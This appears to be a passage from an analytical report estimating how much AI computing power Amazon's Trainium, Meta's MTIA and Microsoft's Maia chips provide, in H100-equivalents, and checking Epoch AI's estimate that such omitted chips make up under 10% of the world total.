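Garman said in December that AWS expects its first Trainium4 servers to start arriving in the second half of 2027. Jassy wrote in his April letter that broad availability was about 18 months away, which is consistent with that timing. Garman said Trainium4 will have ten times Trainium3's speed in 4-bit formats, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory.

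Trainium4's tenfold gain in 4-bit speed will not raise its H100e figure tenfold, because H100e measures 8-bit speed. Trainium3 is no faster at 4-bit than at 8-bit, while many newer chips run 4-bit calculations twice as fast as 8-bit ones. If Trainium4 does too, its 8-bit speed would be five times Trainium3's, and each chip would count as a little over 6 H100e. Amazon could then add more computing power than in 2026 while making far fewer chips.

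Amazon has little reason to make fewer chips, because demand is high. OpenAI has committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. At Trainium3's estimated power use, that would take about 1.5 million chips, more than Amazon's estimated output for all of 2026. Anthropic's contract adds to this demand.

Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to companies that will run it in their own data centres. Jassy wrote in his April letter that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to others (Digital Applied). In July he told analysts there was a "real chance" of selling Trainium outside AWS (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*), and in October he said Amazon intended to do so in late 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, expect the first sales to be of Trainium3. They trace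 the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025, which moved Annapurna out of AWS and gave it its own profit-and-loss account.

Ehsan (2026) notes in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that Amazon did not disclose important terms of the plan. If Amazon reports these sales separately, analysts could divide the revenue by a price per chip, as they do for Nvidia, to estimate directly how many chips it sells. They would still have to estimate how many it keeps.

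## Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips by March 2026, but they probably made up less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Most were small chips used to help choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft launched a far more powerful chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, but did not say how many it would make.

### Hundreds of thousands of small chips

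Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, published on 11 March 2026, reported that the company had deployed "hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production". That could mean anything from 200,000 to 900,000, and Meta did not break the number down by generation. Epoch AI thinks most were the older MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, because the MTIA 300 had only just launched.

A shorter announcement that month supports this. In it, Meta (2026) wrote that it used the hundreds of thousands of chips for inference on posts and ads. The MTIA 300 is for training the models that rank posts and ads.

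The MTIA 200 probably accounts for most of the older chips. Meta started developing the first MTIA in 2020 and planned a full rollout for 2022, but decided not to use it widely, according to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*.

Both chips are slow by current standards. Meta lists the MTIA 100 at 102.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the MTIA 200 at 354 trillion, or 708 trillion with sparsity. Using the dense speeds, an MTIA 100 counts as 0.05 H100e and an MTIA 200 as 0.18.

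| Chips deployed | H100e if all are MTIA 100 | H100e if all are MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| 900,000 | 47,000 | 161,000 |

Even 900,000 MTIA 200s would have the computing power of just 239,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. That would be about 0.8% of the 20 million H100e in the world at the end of 2025, and 200,000 MTIA 200s would provide about 0.2%.

Meta's payments to Broadcom, which co-develops MTIA, provide a rough check on the count. Epoch AI reports that Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024. Nobody outside the companies knows the price of an MTIA 200, but Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $2,700 for the TPU v5e, another small inference chip. At that price, $987 million would buy about 370,000 chips. The true number could be lower, because some of the money may have gone to networking equipment or design work on later chips, or higher, if the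 MTIA 200 was cheaper than Google's chip.

Meta may soon stop disclosing this figure. It disclosed the payments because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board. He was due to leave when his term expired at the 2026 annual meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026).

Data centre evidence helps little in counting these chips because they use so little electricity. Meta lists the MTIA 200's maximum power as 90 watts, so 900,000 would draw about 81 megawatts, not counting the servers around them. Meta planned to deploy 7 gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026, so an analyst using satellite images of its buildings could easily miss the entire MTIA fleet.

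### From recommendations to generative AI

Meta built its first three MTIA chips for ranking and recommendation, its main AI workload before generative AI took off. The third, the MTIA 300, is much larger than the first two. It performs 1.2 petaflops in MX8, an 8-bit format, and has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its computing power is about 0.61 H100e, slightly less than a Trainium2's.

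If some of the hundreds of thousands of chips were MTIA 300s, Meta's total would be higher than the table shows. Every 100,000 of them would add about 61,000 H100e.

Meta (2026) said in August that its next generation of chips builds on the way the MTIA 300 handles communication between chips. The next three chips can also do recommendation work, but Meta plans to use them mainly to run generative AI models.

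| Chip | 8-bit petaflops | H100e per chip | Meta's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 1.2 | 0.6 | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | 6 | 3.0 | Manufacturing from September 2026 |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | 6–10 | 3–5 | Mass deployment in early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | 10 | 5.1 | Mass deployment in 2027 |

The figure for the MTIA 400 comes from Meta's statement that it is 400% faster than the MTIA 300 in 8-bit calculations, or five times as fast. The range for the MTIA 450 is based on the assumption that its speed lies between those of the MTIA 400 and 500. For inference, the gains in memory bandwidth may matter more than the gains in speed. Meta doubled the bandwidth from the MTIA 400 to the 450 and plans to add another 50% with the 500.

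A future chip count from Meta will mean little unless it gives the generation, since about 53,000 MTIA 400s would match 900,000 MTIA 200s. Meta also plans to release a new chip roughly every six months, so it could be producing or using several generations at once. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 fit the same racks and network equipment, and Tom's Hardware points out that Meta can install them without building new data centres. Outside analysts may therefore have no construction to observe.

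### When the MTIA 400 arrives

Meta planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris in September 2026, according to an internal memo described in *Exclusive-Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026). Iris must be the MTIA 400, because it was one of four chips Meta unveiled in March, and of those the MTIA 300 was already in production and the other two have different code names. Meta had tested Iris for six weeks and found no major problems. TSMC makes the chip, and Meta has a long-term agreement with Samsung for memory.

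A September start leaves little time for deliveries in 2026. If the date in the memo refers to packaging, the first chips would ship in about November, assuming Epoch AI's typical lag of eight weeks. If it refers to the start of wafer production at TSMC, large shipments would probably not come until 2027.

Broadcom's comments suggest the earlier timing. In September, Tan listed the chips Broadcom had delivered to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in the previous quarter. For Meta, he said only that he expected production shipments in the current quarter, which ended around the start of November (Constellation Research). He described the chip as one for inference and recommendation, which fits the MTIA 400. Meta's absence from the list of deliveries also suggests that Broadcom shipped few MTIA chips of any kind over the summer.

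Meta may not meet its schedule. Paul and colleagues write that Meta's chip programme has floundered since it began more than five years ago. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some analysts were worried in March 2026 about the development of the next MTIA, though Tan said he expected it to give Broadcom a big boost.

### Three gigawatts by the end of 2028

Meta and Broadcom expanded their partnership in April 2026, with an initial commitment of more than 1 gigawatt. Tan later told analysts that Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA capacity by the end of 2028, according to VectorShift's transcript. Broadcom had received an order for the first gigawatt, including networking equipment, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027. None of this capacity counts towards 2026 production.

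Neither company has said how many chips are in a gigawatt, but Broadcom's revenue forecast allows a rough estimate. Broadcom expects more than $100 billion in AI revenue in 2027 from about 10 gigawatts, or around $10 billion per gigawatt. In recent quarters, AI accelerators made up about 60% to 73% of its AI revenue, and networking made up the rest. The chips in Meta's first gigawatt might therefore cost $6 billion to $7.3 billion.

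The new MTIA chips are faster than Google's seventh-generation TPU, so they could cost more than the roughly $12,000 that Epoch AI thinks Google pays for each TPU. If they cost $12,000 to $20,000 each, the first gigawatt would contain 300,000 to 600,000 chips. At 3 to 5 H100e per chip, they would add 0.9 to 3 million H100e. Even the low end is close to the 944,000 H100e of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had at the end of 2025.

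Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies a similar amount of MTIA capacity. The bank expects Meta to save about $8.5 billion that year by using its own chips, according to Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*. It assumes that Meta will deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity for about $200 billion, that chips make up 60% of the cost, and that MTIA is 40% cheaper than the alternatives. Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the savings, but the result is actually $48 billion:

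$200 billion × 60% × 40% = $48 billion

That would be the saving if MTIA replaced all other chips. To save $8.5 billion, Meta would have to replace about 18% of them by value with MTIA, or 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts if the share of power is the same. That is almost exactly the size of Broadcom's first order. But Broadcom won't start delivering it until the second half of 2027, so Meta would need either very fast deliveries or other MTIA orders to deploy a full gigawatt within the year.

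Some forecasts are more ambitious and harder to check. In *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, Liu (2026) reports that industry sources said in July 2026 that Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. The sources named Qualcomm, MediaTek and Arm as partners alongside Broadcom. If those three firms also supply accelerators, Broadcom's 3 gigawatts will be only part of Meta's output.

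The memo about Iris set a target of 14 gigawatts of total computing capacity for 2027, double the 7 gigawatts planned for 2026. Most of the 2027 capacity will go to chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. One gigawatt of MTIA would be about 7% of the target.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft introduced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023. Its successor, Maia 200, slipped from 2025 to January 2026. Microsoft said in *Maia 200* that the chip was running in a data centre region near Des Moines, Iowa, and that a region near Phoenix, Arizona, would be next.

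Microsoft built Maia 200 for inference, and TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process. Microsoft planned to use it to run several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for its Copilot assistant and for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Its AI researchers would also use the chip for generating training data and for reinforcement learning.

Microsoft would need only about 370,000 Maia 200 chips to match the computing power of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had received by the end of 2025. Maia 200 performs 10.1 petaflops in 4-bit calculations, twice its 8-bit speed, according to *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026). Its 8-bit speed is therefore 5.05 petaflops, so each chip counts as about 2.55 H100e, twice as much as a Trainium3.

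The trade publication DIGITIMES expects Maia 200's volume to be more than ten times that of Maia 100, according to Hsiao in *Microsoft's Maia 200 volumes set to jump more than tenfold*. That ratio doesn't give a number of chips without a figure for Maia 100. The table shows Maia 200's volume after a tenfold increase from three illustrative Maia 100 volumes, which are not estimates.

| Maia 100 chips | Maia 200 chips at ten times the volume | H100e |
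|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 255,000 |
| 37,000 | 370,000 | 944,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,550,000 |

So the forecast would imply as many Maia 200s as Amazon has Trainium2s if Microsoft had made about 37,000 Maia 100s. Microsoft's launch announcement does not show that output was near that level. It named one region where the chip was already in use, which could mean anything from a few racks to several large buildings.

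Microsoft can connect up to 6,144 Maia 200s in a single cluster, which would have about 15,700 H100e. Reaching 370,000 chips would take about 60 such clusters. Each chip uses up to 750 watts, so together they would draw up to about 280 megawatts before servers and cooling. Microsoft could accommodate that, since a single large AI campus can use more, but it would be a big deployment for a chip that was in only one region at launch.

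Satellite images would not show how many Maia chips Microsoft has, because a hall full of them could look much like one full of Nvidia's from outside. Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 uses the same standard racks and power systems as the GPUs in Microsoft's data centres, and that the two can share a building. The chip also works with either air or liquid cooling.

### Testing the 10% limit

Epoch AI leaves MTIA, Maia, and the chips of Intel and several startups out of its world total because it considers them minor. It puts their combined share at no more than 10%, based on fairly limited research into each company, the supply of memory and packaging, and its belief that it would have heard more about any other chip programme as large as Amazon's.

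Supply evidence based only on high-bandwidth memory would miss Meta's first MTIA, which uses LPDDR5, a cheaper kind of memory. But a million of those chips would come to only about 52,000 H100e, so missing them would hardly change the total.

With 20 million H100e in the chips Epoch AI tracks, the others would need more than 2.2 million to exceed 10% of the total. Generous assumptions for three of the omitted companies give much less than that:

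| Company | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 900,000 MTIA 200s | 161,000 |
| Intel | The top of its 2025 sales target, 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips | 250,000 |
| Groq | $500 million of sales in 2025, at $25,000 per H100e | 20,000 |
| Total | | 431,000 |

Intel's figure is almost certainly too high. The company missed its much smaller sales target in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Groq's figure uses the average price of Nvidia's Hopper chips, because Epoch AI gives only the revenue Groq expected.

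The three together make up about 2% of the world total. The omitted chips would exceed 10% only if Microsoft and the remaining startups had almost 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than one and a half times as much as Amazon had. Maia 200 had not launched by then, so Microsoft's part would have had to come almost entirely from Maia 100. A deployment that large would have been very hard to miss, so Epoch AI's 10% limit seems to hold for 2025.

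Epoch AI also writes that Meta and Microsoft make "far fewer chips" than Google and Amazon (Epoch AI). This is less certain for Meta, because if it had 900,000 chips, that would be more than half of Amazon's 1.6 million at the low estimate for older chips. The difference in computing power is much clearer. Amazon would have at least six times as much as Meta if Meta's chips were all MTIA 200s or older.

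The statement implies a loose upper bound for Microsoft. If "far fewer" means less than a quarter of Amazon's 1.6 million, Microsoft had fewer than 400,000 Maia chips at the end of 2025. Even if each were as fast as an H100, they would provide less than 2% of the world's computing power.

MTIA's and Maia's shares of the world total could both rise in 2026, but the total is growing quickly too. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e by the end of the year, and 1% of it will be 530,000 H100e. To reach that level, Meta would need about 120,000 MTIA 400s or 600,000 MTIA 300s in addition to 900,000 MTIA 200s. MTIA 400 production starts only in September, so MTIA will probably stay below 1% through 2026. Microsoft would need about 208,000 Maia 200s, and DIGITIMES's forecast implies that many if there were at least 21,000 Maia 100s.
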